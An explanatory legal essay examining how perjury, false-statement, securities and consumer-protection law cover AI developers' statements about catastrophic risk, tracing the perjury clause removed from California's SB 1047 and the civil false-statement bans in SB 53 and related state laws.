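# Crimes that already punish lying about AI safety, and what dropping a perjury clause changed

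## The perjury clause in California's SB 1047 and how it was removed

Companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models make statements about how dangerous those models are when they publish test results, describe their safeguards and file reports with governments. A person who knowingly lies in such a statement may commit a crime, even under laws that are not about AI. Perjury, for example, means knowingly stating something false under oath or in a document signed "under penalty of perjury". American law also punishes some unsworn lies to government bodies, as well as lies to investors and lies told to obtain money. In 2024, California legislators put a perjury clause into the AI safety bill SB 1047 and removed it before the final vote, which made it a practical question how far these older crimes cover statements about AI safety.

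Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on 7 February 2024. It covered only developers of very large models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, or one made by training a covered model further at a cost above $10 million. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", the kind of plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk that AI companies now usually call a safety framework. They would also have had to keep the ability to shut the model down, assess before release whether it could cause "critical harm", and hire an outside auditor every year. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks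 on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

### The clause through the drafts

Most of that work would have happened inside companies, where state officials could not easily see it, so the bill required developers to report on it in writing. Under earlier drafts, the reports would have gone to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

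Under the California Legislature's draft of 8 April 2024, a developer could avoid many of the duties by concluding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of its model having a hazardous capability. A developer that reached this conclusion before training had to explain its basis in a certification under penalty of perjury, but the draft did not specify who had to sign it. A developer that did not qualify for the exemption had to certify each year that it had complied with the law. Its chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign this yearly certification, which had no perjury wording.

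Eight days later, in the digest to the California Legislature's draft of 16 April, Legislative Counsel (the Legislature's lawyers, who draft and summarise bills) described the yearly document as "an annual certification under penalty of perjury", still to be signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. By the 5 June draft, developers would have certified under penalty of perjury at up to three points: when claiming the exemption before training, when reporting the results of testing after training, and every year for a model that did not qualify for the exemption.

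The yearly certification in the June draft required the officer to set out the nature and magnitude of the model's hazardous capabilities and the outcome of the capability testing. The officer also had to assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent harm even if the company followed it. The officer would therefore have sworn both to existing test results and to a judgement about what might go wrong.

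Legislative Counsel noted on these drafts that the bill would impose a state-mandated local program by "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". SB 1047 would have expanded the crime by creating new documents to which California's existing perjury law applied, without defining a new offence or amending the Penal Code. An officer who lied in one of them would have faced the same charge as a person who lies in any other sworn filing. The expansion counted as a local program because it would mean more work for county prosecutors and jails, and California's constitution makes the state reimburse local agencies for certain costs that it imposes on them.

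The bill then required fewer sworn documents. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes amendments that abolished the exemption. The digest to the 3 July draft, reproduced by the bill-tracking site Plural Policy, mentions only one sworn document, a certification of compliance with the bill's provisions.

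### The argument about jail

Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, objected to the clause in a letter against the bill, writing that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), an open letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener called this claim "categorically false". He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that Californians already risk perjury charges if they lie on tax returns or driver's license applications. A developer does not commit perjury by making a good-faith mistake or wrongly predicting a model's performance, or because the model later causes harm.

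Given the law as both sides described it, Wiener had the stronger argument. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) made the same point using California's perjury standard, which requires that the defendant stated that information was true while knowing it was false. Failing to foresee something does not meet that standard. The June draft also explicitly protected developers that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith. They still counted as compliant if they reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the remaining duties.

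But Wiener's reply conceded that the bill created some criminal liability. He called Andreessen Horowitz's phrase about "criminal liability" misleading because startups fell outside the bill and the liability was "limited to people who intentionally lie to the government". A narrower worry remained, which Brookings also recorded, that an ambitious prosecutor might bring perjury charges against a company whose statements were merely contestable. Brookings thought the danger was small, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often. It also allowed that an intentional lie about a safety protocol might deserve criminal punishment, given the size of the potential harms.

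### The removal and the veto

On 15 August 2024 a committee of the Assembly, California's lower house, approved the bill with amendments by 11 votes to 3, according to the bill history at LegiPlex. Wiener's office announced that the amendments dropped the penalty of perjury, removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and narrowed the cases in which the state could collect penalties. The amended text followed on 19 August, with further changes on 22 August.

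Much of the yearly document survived, but the officer signing it would no longer do so under penalty of perjury. It became a "statement of compliance" and now went to the Attorney General, California's chief law officer. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign it. In the final text, that officer still had to report the outcome of the company's risk assessment and the risk that the protocol might prove insufficient. They also had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed and the testing that supported the statement. An officer who wanted to lie would therefore have had to give false details.

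In a letter dated 23 August 2024, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition acknowledged the perjury change but argued that the amendments left the vast majority of the bill's core problems in place. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no officer ever signed a statement of compliance under it and no court had to decide the consequences of signing a false one.

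### Conflicting accounts of what remained

People who explained the amendment described its effect differently. Wiener's office announced that civil penalties had replaced the criminal penalties for perjury and that the bill now contained no criminal penalties. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a company to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction or prison. The trade press repeated this version. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the bill "now imposes only civil penalties for false statements to authorities".

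Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, gave a different description. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill imposed "no new criminal liability" and that statements of compliance "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency". Existing California law on false documents includes a felony, so a reader could conclude from the word "new" that an officer who lied to the Attorney General might still go to prison under a statute older than the bill. Brookings gave a third description, in which "California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government" had replaced perjury. On that account, the remaining penalties were financial. Brookings added that the change might not matter much because perjury convictions are so rare.

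The first two accounts can both be true, because crimes elsewhere in the law can apply to documents filed under a bill that has no criminal penalties of its own. Calvin's account is harder to reconcile with the one from Brookings, unless the "existing law" on false documents is civil, or is criminal but doesn't cover a statement like this one.

The digest to the 22 August version, shown beside the final version in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), no longer mentions perjury, and Legislative Counsel changed the entry for a state-mandated local program from "yes" to "no". Both changes are consistent with a bill that neither creates nor widens a crime. But the digest describes only what a bill changes, so it does not show whether an existing crime would have covered a false statement of compliance.

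Under the final text of SB 1047, the Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the large civil penalty for developers, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, applied only where the violation caused death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A false statement of compliance discovered before any harm occurred would probably not have triggered that penalty, though the Attorney General could still have asked for an injunction or argued that the lie itself created an imminent threat. The bill expressly banned auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports, but it had no equivalent ban for developers' yearly statements of compliance. It banned developers' false statements about their safety protocols only when these were made in a way that already violated another state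 law. Any standard civil liability for lying in these documents therefore lay mostly outside SB 1047.

Two further provisions preserved the effect of other laws. One stated that the enforcement section did not limit the application of other laws, and the other made the bill's duties cumulative with duties under existing law. The second predated the August compromise and appeared in nearly the same words in the 5 June draft, which still had the perjury clause. Any existing crimes that cover lying about AI safety would therefore have applied both alongside the perjury clause and after its removal. The amendment removed at most the difference between perjury and those crimes, which depends on what each crime requires.

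### A test case

An invented example makes the comparison easier. No real company, model or officer stands behind it.

A developer's safety framework contains a rule about biological risk. The company must add extra safeguards once novices using its model can complete more than 25% of the steps in a hazardous laboratory protocol. The company runs the trial, and the novices complete 40%. An officer of the company reads the result, understands that it is over the line, and writes: "Testing found the model below threshold." The officer then sends that same sentence to six recipients:

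- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency
- a federal body that tests AI models
- a federal investigator who is looking into the company
- investors who are deciding whether to buy its shares
- a business customer who is deciding whether to pay for the model
- the public, through the company's website

The state filing has a real counterpart in SB 53, the AI safety law California enacted in 2025. The law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack.

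The example is deliberately simple. The threshold is a number in the company's own document, the result is another number, and the officer knows both. None of Wiener's defences applies, because the officer has not made an honest mistake or a prediction. Real statements about AI risk are seldom this clear. A company might have run several trials with different results, or its staff might disagree about who counts as a novice. The lie stays the same here, so only its recipient and form vary, and the older crimes differ on those two points.

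Under either version of SB 1047, the false claim "below threshold" would have appeared in a required filing. The 5 June draft required the yearly certification to include the outcome of capability testing, so the officer would have signed the claim under penalty of perjury. The August text required the statement of compliance to include the outcome of the risk assessment, so the officer would have sent the same claim, unsworn, to the Attorney General.

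## When a statement about AI risk counts as a lie in law

The officer in the test case read one result and reported another. For most of the crimes that might apply, a prosecutor has to prove that the statement was false, that the person who made it knew it was false, and that it was material, meaning that it could influence a decision by the person or body receiving it. Some laws leave one of these out. A shareholder can sue under one federal securities provision without showing that anyone intended to deceive, and California's felony of filing a false document has no materiality test. All three requirements are somewhat hard to apply to statements about AI risk, and falsity is the hardest.

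### Falsity

A factual statement can be false without being a lie, because the speaker may believe it. In the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan imagined a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper set a month earlier, her statement is false even if she has not heard about it.

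"Testing found the model below threshold" is also plainly false, because the 40% completion rate is above the 25% threshold. The statement would be harder to prove false if the company's framework had set the threshold at "significant" help to novices. The officer could then argue that a 40% completion rate was not significant, and the prosecutor would have to prove what the word meant.

Many misleading statements are true. Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had sought protection from its creditors, and in 1966 a creditor's lawyer questioned him under oath about its assets. Bronston truthfully said he had no Swiss bank accounts. When the lawyer asked if he had ever had one, he answered that "the company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich". This was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

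In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The federal perjury statute applies to a witness who states something "which he does not believe to be true", and Bronston believed what he had said. The justices also thought the lawyer should have noticed that the answer did not fit the question, and should have asked again.

The justices' point about the lawyer does not fit AI safety reports well. A developer writes its own report and chooses what goes into it, and nobody is there to ask follow-up questions. They recognised this difference in a footnote, explaining that fraud law is stricter about true statements that create a false impression because the speaker usually selects and arranges them. But the same wording in the perjury statute covers written reports and testimony, so an officer who swore only to true sentences would still have a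 strong defence under federal law. California's courts interpret the state's own perjury law.

The Court took a similar approach to unsworn statements in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had taken out three loans totaling $219,000 from one bank, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, took over collecting the debt. When the FDIC's loan servicer billed him for about $269,000 including interest, Thompson disputed the figure and said he had borrowed $110,000.

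A jury convicted a man under a statute that punishes false statements meant to influence the FDIC. The appeals court upheld the conviction because it read the statute to cover misleading statements too. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading, because "false" means "not true" and a misleading statement can be true. In one example from the argument, a surgeon truthfully mentions having performed an operation a hundred times but leaves out that only one patient survived it.

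The justices sent Thompson's case back instead of acquitting him, leaving the appeals court to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found his statements false. They agreed that context matters to that question. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito imagined a mother who finds only crumbs on a plate that had held 12 cookies and asks her daughter whether she ate them all. If the daughter ate all 12 and answers "I ate three", her words are literally true but false as an answer to that question.

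The same reasoning could apply to safety reports. Suppose a company runs three trials and the model exceeds the threshold in one. If the law requires the company to report the outcome of its testing and the officer writes "two trials found the model below threshold", a jury could treat the sentence as an incomplete answer to the state's question, and so as false. In *Bronston*, the Supreme Court similarly doubted that a person who entered a store 50 times could truthfully answer "five" when asked how many times they had entered. On the company's website, where nobody has asked for every result, the same sentence is more likely to be misleading but true.

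Congress has used the word "misleading" in some other laws, including securities law, so a half-truth that does not violate the statute in *Thompson* may still violate another.

A developer might also leave out a subject entirely. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned terminals that stored, among other things, a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. The company did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

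An investor sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). The justices distinguished a half-truth, which leaves out information needed to qualify something the speaker has said, from a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing. They held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the misleading-statements part of the main securities fraud rule, even if another rule required the company to disclose the information. The federal securities regulator can still enforce that other rule.

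An AI company that publishes nothing about biological risk has therefore made a pure omission. If it publishes a summary headed "results of our catastrophic risk testing" and leaves out the biological result, investors could argue that the summary is a half-truth.

Silence can be a crime under Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, the main federal law against unsworn lies to the government. Besides false statements, it covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that prosecutors who charge concealment must prove that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. A law requiring developers to report particular test results to a federal agency could create that duty.

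Much of what developers write about catastrophic risk is opinion, because no test directly measures the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors "we believe" its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

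The justices left investors three ways to challenge an opinion. First, the speaker may not hold it, which makes the statement false about the speaker's own belief. Second, it may contain a false fact, as when a developer writes "we believe the risk is low because novices gained nothing from the model" though the trial showed that they gained a lot. Third, readers may reasonably take the opinion to imply that the speaker did certain work to reach it, and be misled if the speaker didn't. An opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker knew of some evidence against it.

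*Omnicare* was a civil case, and the argument about implied work relied on a part of securities law that covers misleading omissions. After *Thompson*, a prosecutor using a statute that punishes only false statements would find that argument harder to make. The other two ways of challenging an opinion depend on something being untrue, so they are easier to use in criminal cases.

### Knowledge

Perjury and the federal false-statement offence, Section 1001, both require that the speaker knew the statement was false. Section 1001 requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", which the Congressional Research Service explains as knowing the statement is false, intending to deceive, and knowing the conduct is unlawful.

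An honest mistake does not meet either standard. If a colleague mistypes 41% as 14% and the officer copies the figure into a report, the report is false but the officer has not lied. Good faith also protects the officer, because a person who sincerely believes a statement does not know that it is false. A belief can be unreasonable and still sincere, but the more unreasonable it is, the harder it will be for a jury to accept that the officer held it.

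Later discoveries do not turn an honest statement into a lie either. Some federal courts instruct juries that a statement is false if it was "untrue when made", according to Alito's opinion in *Thompson*. This matters for AI because users often find ways to get better results from a model after its release. A company that truthfully reports a low score in March has not lied if someone obtains a much higher one in June with better prompts.

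Officers cannot always protect themselves by avoiding the facts. Courts treat a person as knowing that a statement is false if they consciously disregarded the likelihood that it was false or "averted his eyes" from that likelihood, a phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Lawyers call this willful blindness. If the officer hears that the trial has gone badly and tells the evaluation team not to send the results until after the filing deadline, a jury could conclude that the officer chose not to know. An officer who never asked because nothing suggested a problem would be in a much better position.

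Knowledge is harder to prove in large companies because the people who run the tests often do not sign the reports. Whose knowledge counts is a separate question. Perjury charges and convictions are rare, which Brookings attributes to the difficulty of proving intent. The test case avoids this problem because the officer reads the result before writing the sentence.

### Materiality

In the Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Gaudin* (1995), both sides accepted that a statement is material if it could influence, or would naturally tend to influence, what the body receiving it decides. The Fifth Circuit (1996), a federal appeals court, explained that under *Gaudin* a jury first determines what the defendant stated and what decision the agency was trying to make, then whether the statement mattered to that decision.

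False testimony can be material even if it misled nobody, according to the Justice Department's *1748. Elements Of Perjury*, part of an archived manual for federal prosecutors. The Congressional Research Service quotes an appeals court that went further, holding that a false statement can be material even if the decision maker already knew it was false.

For AI safety reports, the difficult part is identifying a decision that a false statement could influence. An agency that approves drugs or aircraft decides whether a product can be sold, so a false test result plainly bears on that decision. An agency that only receives reports from AI developers may have no such decision to make, and a defence lawyer could argue that the false statement had no decision to influence. A prosecutor could reply that the agency still decides whether to ask questions, warn other officials or refer the company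 for investigation.

The size of the falsehood also matters. In the test case, the lie hides that the company's own rule requires more safeguards, which any official checking on the company would want to know. If novices had instead completed 15% of the steps and the officer had reported 12%, both figures would be below the 25% line. The officer would still have lied, but the lie might not be capable of changing a decision that depends on the threshold. It could, however, be material to an official tracking how quickly models are improving.

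### Five sentences about a model

Each sentence below would leave a reader with a false belief about a model's risk, but the law treats them differently.

**"Testing found the model below threshold"** meets all three requirements in the test case. The officer's best defence would be to claim that "testing" referred to an earlier trial with a lower score. A jury would then have to decide what the sentence meant in a report on the current model, and why the officer left out the later result.

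An author who writes "we judge the risk low" without believing it has lied about their own view, even if no one can prove the estimate wrong. The wording of the federal perjury statute fits this case well, since it refers to what the speaker "does not believe to be true". A prosecutor would need evidence of the author's real view, such as a message sent the same day that called the risk high. A warning from a worried colleague would be weaker evidence, because it shows only that the author had heard another opinion.

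The word "we" complicates this. If the company's risk committee concluded that the risk was low, the sentence accurately reports the company's judgement even if the author privately disagreed. The author may have behaved badly by staying silent, but it would be hard to call the sentence false.

If a company writes "we found no evidence that the model helps novices" when nobody ran a test, the sentence is literally true, because a company that hasn't looked for evidence hasn't found any. Under *Thompson*, that could defeat a charge of making a false statement. The defence would be weaker if the sentence appeared in a section where the law requires the company to report test results, because officials would understand it to describe a test. Investors could argue that it was a half-truth. The sentence "our tests found no evidence" would be false wherever it appeared, because there were no tests.

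Suppose a company reports that "novices completed 10% of the steps" in a test. Participants had one hour with a version of the model that refused most biology questions, and the company then released a version that answered them. If the report omits these conditions, readers cannot judge the result for themselves, and the accurate score is a half-truth. That may matter in a securities or fraud case, but it is difficult to prosecute as a false statement.

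Willful blindness would not solve this problem for the prosecutor, because it can show that an officer knew a statement was false, but the score is true. It would become relevant if the officer also wrote that the model "cannot help novices" after arranging the trial to avoid finding out whether it could.

A developer can also test a model poorly in good faith, so a low score from a weak test is not, by itself, evidence of deceit. Brookings points out that it is difficult to bring out the full capabilities of advanced language models and that good practice is still developing. A prosecutor would need more, such as a message asking for test conditions that would keep the score down.

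A person who says "We will repeat the trial before release" is telling the listener what they intend at the time. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court treated a person's state of mind as a fact that they can misrepresent, and the same reasoning could cover a promise the speaker never intends to keep. Breaking the promise does not prove that the speaker lied, because a promise about the future is neither true nor false when it is made. *Omnicare* was a civil case about opinions, so a prosecutor relying on it would be asking a court to extend it.

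Proof would again be the main obstacle. A company might drop a trial because a contractor withdrew, a deadline moved or the managers changed their minds. To show that the promise was a lie when it was made, a prosecutor would look for evidence from that time, such as a plan that scheduled the release without the trial.

### The objection that risk estimates are too imprecise

In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the perjury clause would punish officers for judgement calls about what harms a model might reasonably cause or enable, and how likely the safety protocol was to fail to prevent them.

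The firm argued that statements about such risks are inherently imprecise, so officers have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them. They could then face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The firm also argued that fear of prosecution would discourage AI development, and that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the documents less informative.

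Wiener had already written that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions are not perjury. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but said the precise California standard was "willfulness", which it defined as a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the relevant facts. This correction does little to support the firm's argument, because an officer who makes an honest misjudgement does not know the facts that would make the statement false.

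The claim about imprecision is right for estimates of risk, but not for everything an officer might have to certify. A test result can be a number, and whether a company ran a test is a matter of fact. Imprecision also makes perjury harder to prove. If an officer writes that the risk "appears low, though we cannot rule out serious misuse", it is hard to identify a fact that would make the sentence false.

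The firm was also right that officers would have to make judgement calls. But a sworn judgement is an opinion, and an officer who sincerely holds it has not knowingly stated anything false. Wiener's reply applies even if the judgement turns out to be badly wrong.

The claim that officers could face prosecution for leaving out a risk is the weakest part of the argument. Omitting one risk does not make the statements about the others false. An officer could commit perjury by swearing that a list was complete while knowing that it was not. But an officer who left out a risk because it seemed too remote would have made an honest judgement, which perjury law does not punish. The phrase "regardless of likelihood" also weakens the firm's argument, because the less likely a risk is, the easier it is to believe that an officer left it out honestly.

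The objection still holds in a narrower form, because prosecutors usually have to infer what someone believed from other evidence, and AI companies employ people who disagree about risk. A prosecutor might treat one alarmed email as proof that the officer did not believe the certified estimate. Wiener's reply explains why an honest officer should not be convicted, but such an officer could still face an expensive investigation. The bill's phrase "may reasonably cause or enable" also gave officers no clear point at which a risk became too remote to mention.

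The predicted long lists of risks could appear even if nobody went to prison, because lawyers advise clients to avoid disputes as well as convictions, and adding a remote risk to a document takes little effort. Andreessen Horowitz cited a 2021 study of financial reporting which found that, above a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Safety reports could become less useful in the same way, though the threat of civil penalties would also give companies a reason to pad them.

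Padding would do less damage to test results, because an officer who has to report a trial's completion rate can hide it among extra risks only if the reader misses it. The objection therefore supports limiting the oath to facts, such as which tests the company ran and what they found, more than it supports removing the oath. Officers could have included unsworn estimates of future harm in the same document.

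## Civil bans on false statements in the state AI safety laws

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its only penalties are civil, and it does not require any officer to make a sworn statement.

### The ban in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains two bans on false statements. The first bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The second bars a large frontier developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

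A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition is narrow enough that a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside the ban.

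The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and private parties cannot sue over noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a smaller share for a bigger company.

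The penalty clause is also limited to large frontier developers, while the first ban covers all frontier developers. If a startup with $100 million in revenue trained a frontier model and lied about the model's biological risks, it would break the law without owing the $1 million penalty. The Attorney General might still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices generally.

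Both bans apply to the developer. An officer who writes a false statement on the company's behalf faces no penalty under SB 53, whereas SB 1047's perjury clause would have exposed the signing officer to prosecution.

### What the ban reaches that a crime may not

The word "misleading" covers half-truths, which the Supreme Court held in *Thompson* fall outside the federal bank-insurance statute. One example is the accurate 10% score from a test of a model that refused most biology questions. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would only need to show that reporting the score without the test conditions was materially misleading. The company would then have to rely on the exception.

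The Attorney General does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. The exception applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. An officer who sincerely believes something absurd has a defence to perjury, but the company may have no defence under the act. Unknowingly copying a colleague's typing error into a report is not a crime either, but the Attorney General could argue that the statement was unreasonable if the company had no second check on a number used to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. The act does not specify who must prove the exception, though courts usually put that burden on the party relying on it.

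The ban also applies no matter who receives the statement. Many false-statement crimes cover only statements to a government body, while securities fraud requires a connection to investments and wire fraud a connection to money or property. SB 53's ban covers false statements about catastrophic risk in a blog post, an interview or a sales call. It also covers exaggerating the risk, for example if a developer falsely advertised its model as able to design a pandemic virus, perhaps to impress investors.

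### Which documents go to the state

The audience matters much more for the older crimes, so it is useful to know where each of SB 53's documents goes.

| Document under SB 53 | Who produces it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, with a justification for any material change | Large frontier developers | Company website |
| Transparency report: release date, intended uses, restrictions and similar details | All frontier developers | Company website |
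| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for a new model, and their results, in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Company website |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, confidentially |
| Critical safety incident report, within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
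| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, within 24 hours | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Declaration that the developer will follow a designated federal reporting standard instead | Frontier developers that choose this route | Office of Emergency Services |
| Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Any developer that redacts | The company's own files |

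The test results outsiders most want to see are for models going on sale, and these appear in a published document that the developer does not have to file with any agency. The state receives risk assessments only for models that the company uses internally. Whether false entries in those filings are also a state felony depends on California's older law on false documents.

The filings are hard for outsiders to check because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use reports to staff who need to see them. Probably only someone who works for the company or the state could notice a contradiction between the company's website and its quarterly summary. SB 53 protects some of these employees. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents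 for telling the Attorney General that the company broke the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it did.

### New York, Illinois and outside auditors

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Her office announced that the state's Attorney General could sue large developers that made false statements or failed to submit required reports, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The incident reports are New York's counterpart to California's filings.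 After further amendments, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, so an auditor could lie to protect a client, or a developer could lie to its auditor. A law that names only one of them may miss the other's lies. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but its ban on false statements covers only developers. An evaluator who invented a reassuring result would not violate it. The developer that published the result would have to show that it had relied on the evaluator honestly and reasonably, which should be easy if it had no reason for suspicion and hard if its own tests had shown the opposite. SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's ban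 on misrepresentations by auditors.

### Free speech

The First Amendment protects some lies. At a public meeting in 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. A federal law made that lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected as a class. He distinguished perjury, fraud and lies to government officials, which damage a legal process or win the speaker something of value. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test but agreed that the law covered too much harmless lying.

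A false report to the Office of Emergency Services fits Kennedy's category of lies to the government, so the ban is secure there. It is also fairly secure for statements made to sell a model, because the Supreme Court has held since *Central Hudson* (1980) that states may ban misleading commercial speech. The ban is harder to defend when applied to an essay on a company's website about the risks of advanced AI, because the developer could argue that the essay contributes to a public debate and sells nothing.

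The First Amendment argument against these bans is stronger when the state does not have to prove a knowing lie. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed a state to sue fundraisers for fraud partly because the state had to prove that they knew their statements were false and meant to mislead donors. SB 53's exception gives speakers some protection, but less than that burden of proof does. A court could avoid the First Amendment problem by treating a developer's statements about its own product as commercial speech, and I expect the Attorney General to bring an early case over that kind of statement.

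The duty to publish raises a separate question: whether a state can make a company speak at all. xAI has sued over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to PPC Land, xAI argues that the law compels speech and must therefore pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. LawAI describes a second claim, that publication would take the company's trade secrets without compensation. A challenger to SB 53 could also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

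SB 53 is better protected against the trade-secret claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Its provisions are also severable, so the ban on false statements could survive if a court struck down the publication duties.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, can act against "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It opened an inquiry into AI companies in 2026. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The agency does not have to prove intent, and it presumes that claims about safety are material. Companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

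The FTC has applied these rules to claims about AI performance. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it was 53% accurate. A false biological test result on a sales page would be a similar claim, though a company might argue that people choosing a chatbot do not care how much it helps novices in a laboratory.

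The agency can order a company to stop deceptive conduct and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks the order, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering money in court for a first deception.

### Does the ban reward silence?

A ban on misleading statements makes speaking riskier than staying quiet, because the more a developer publishes about its model's dangers, the more statements the Attorney General can examine. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that AI companies had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a ban on its own could have discouraged them from doing so.

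SB 53 addresses this by also requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and assessment results. A developer that fails to publish them faces the same maximum penalty as one that lies in them, so it gains nothing by staying silent on those subjects. The good-faith exception also protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

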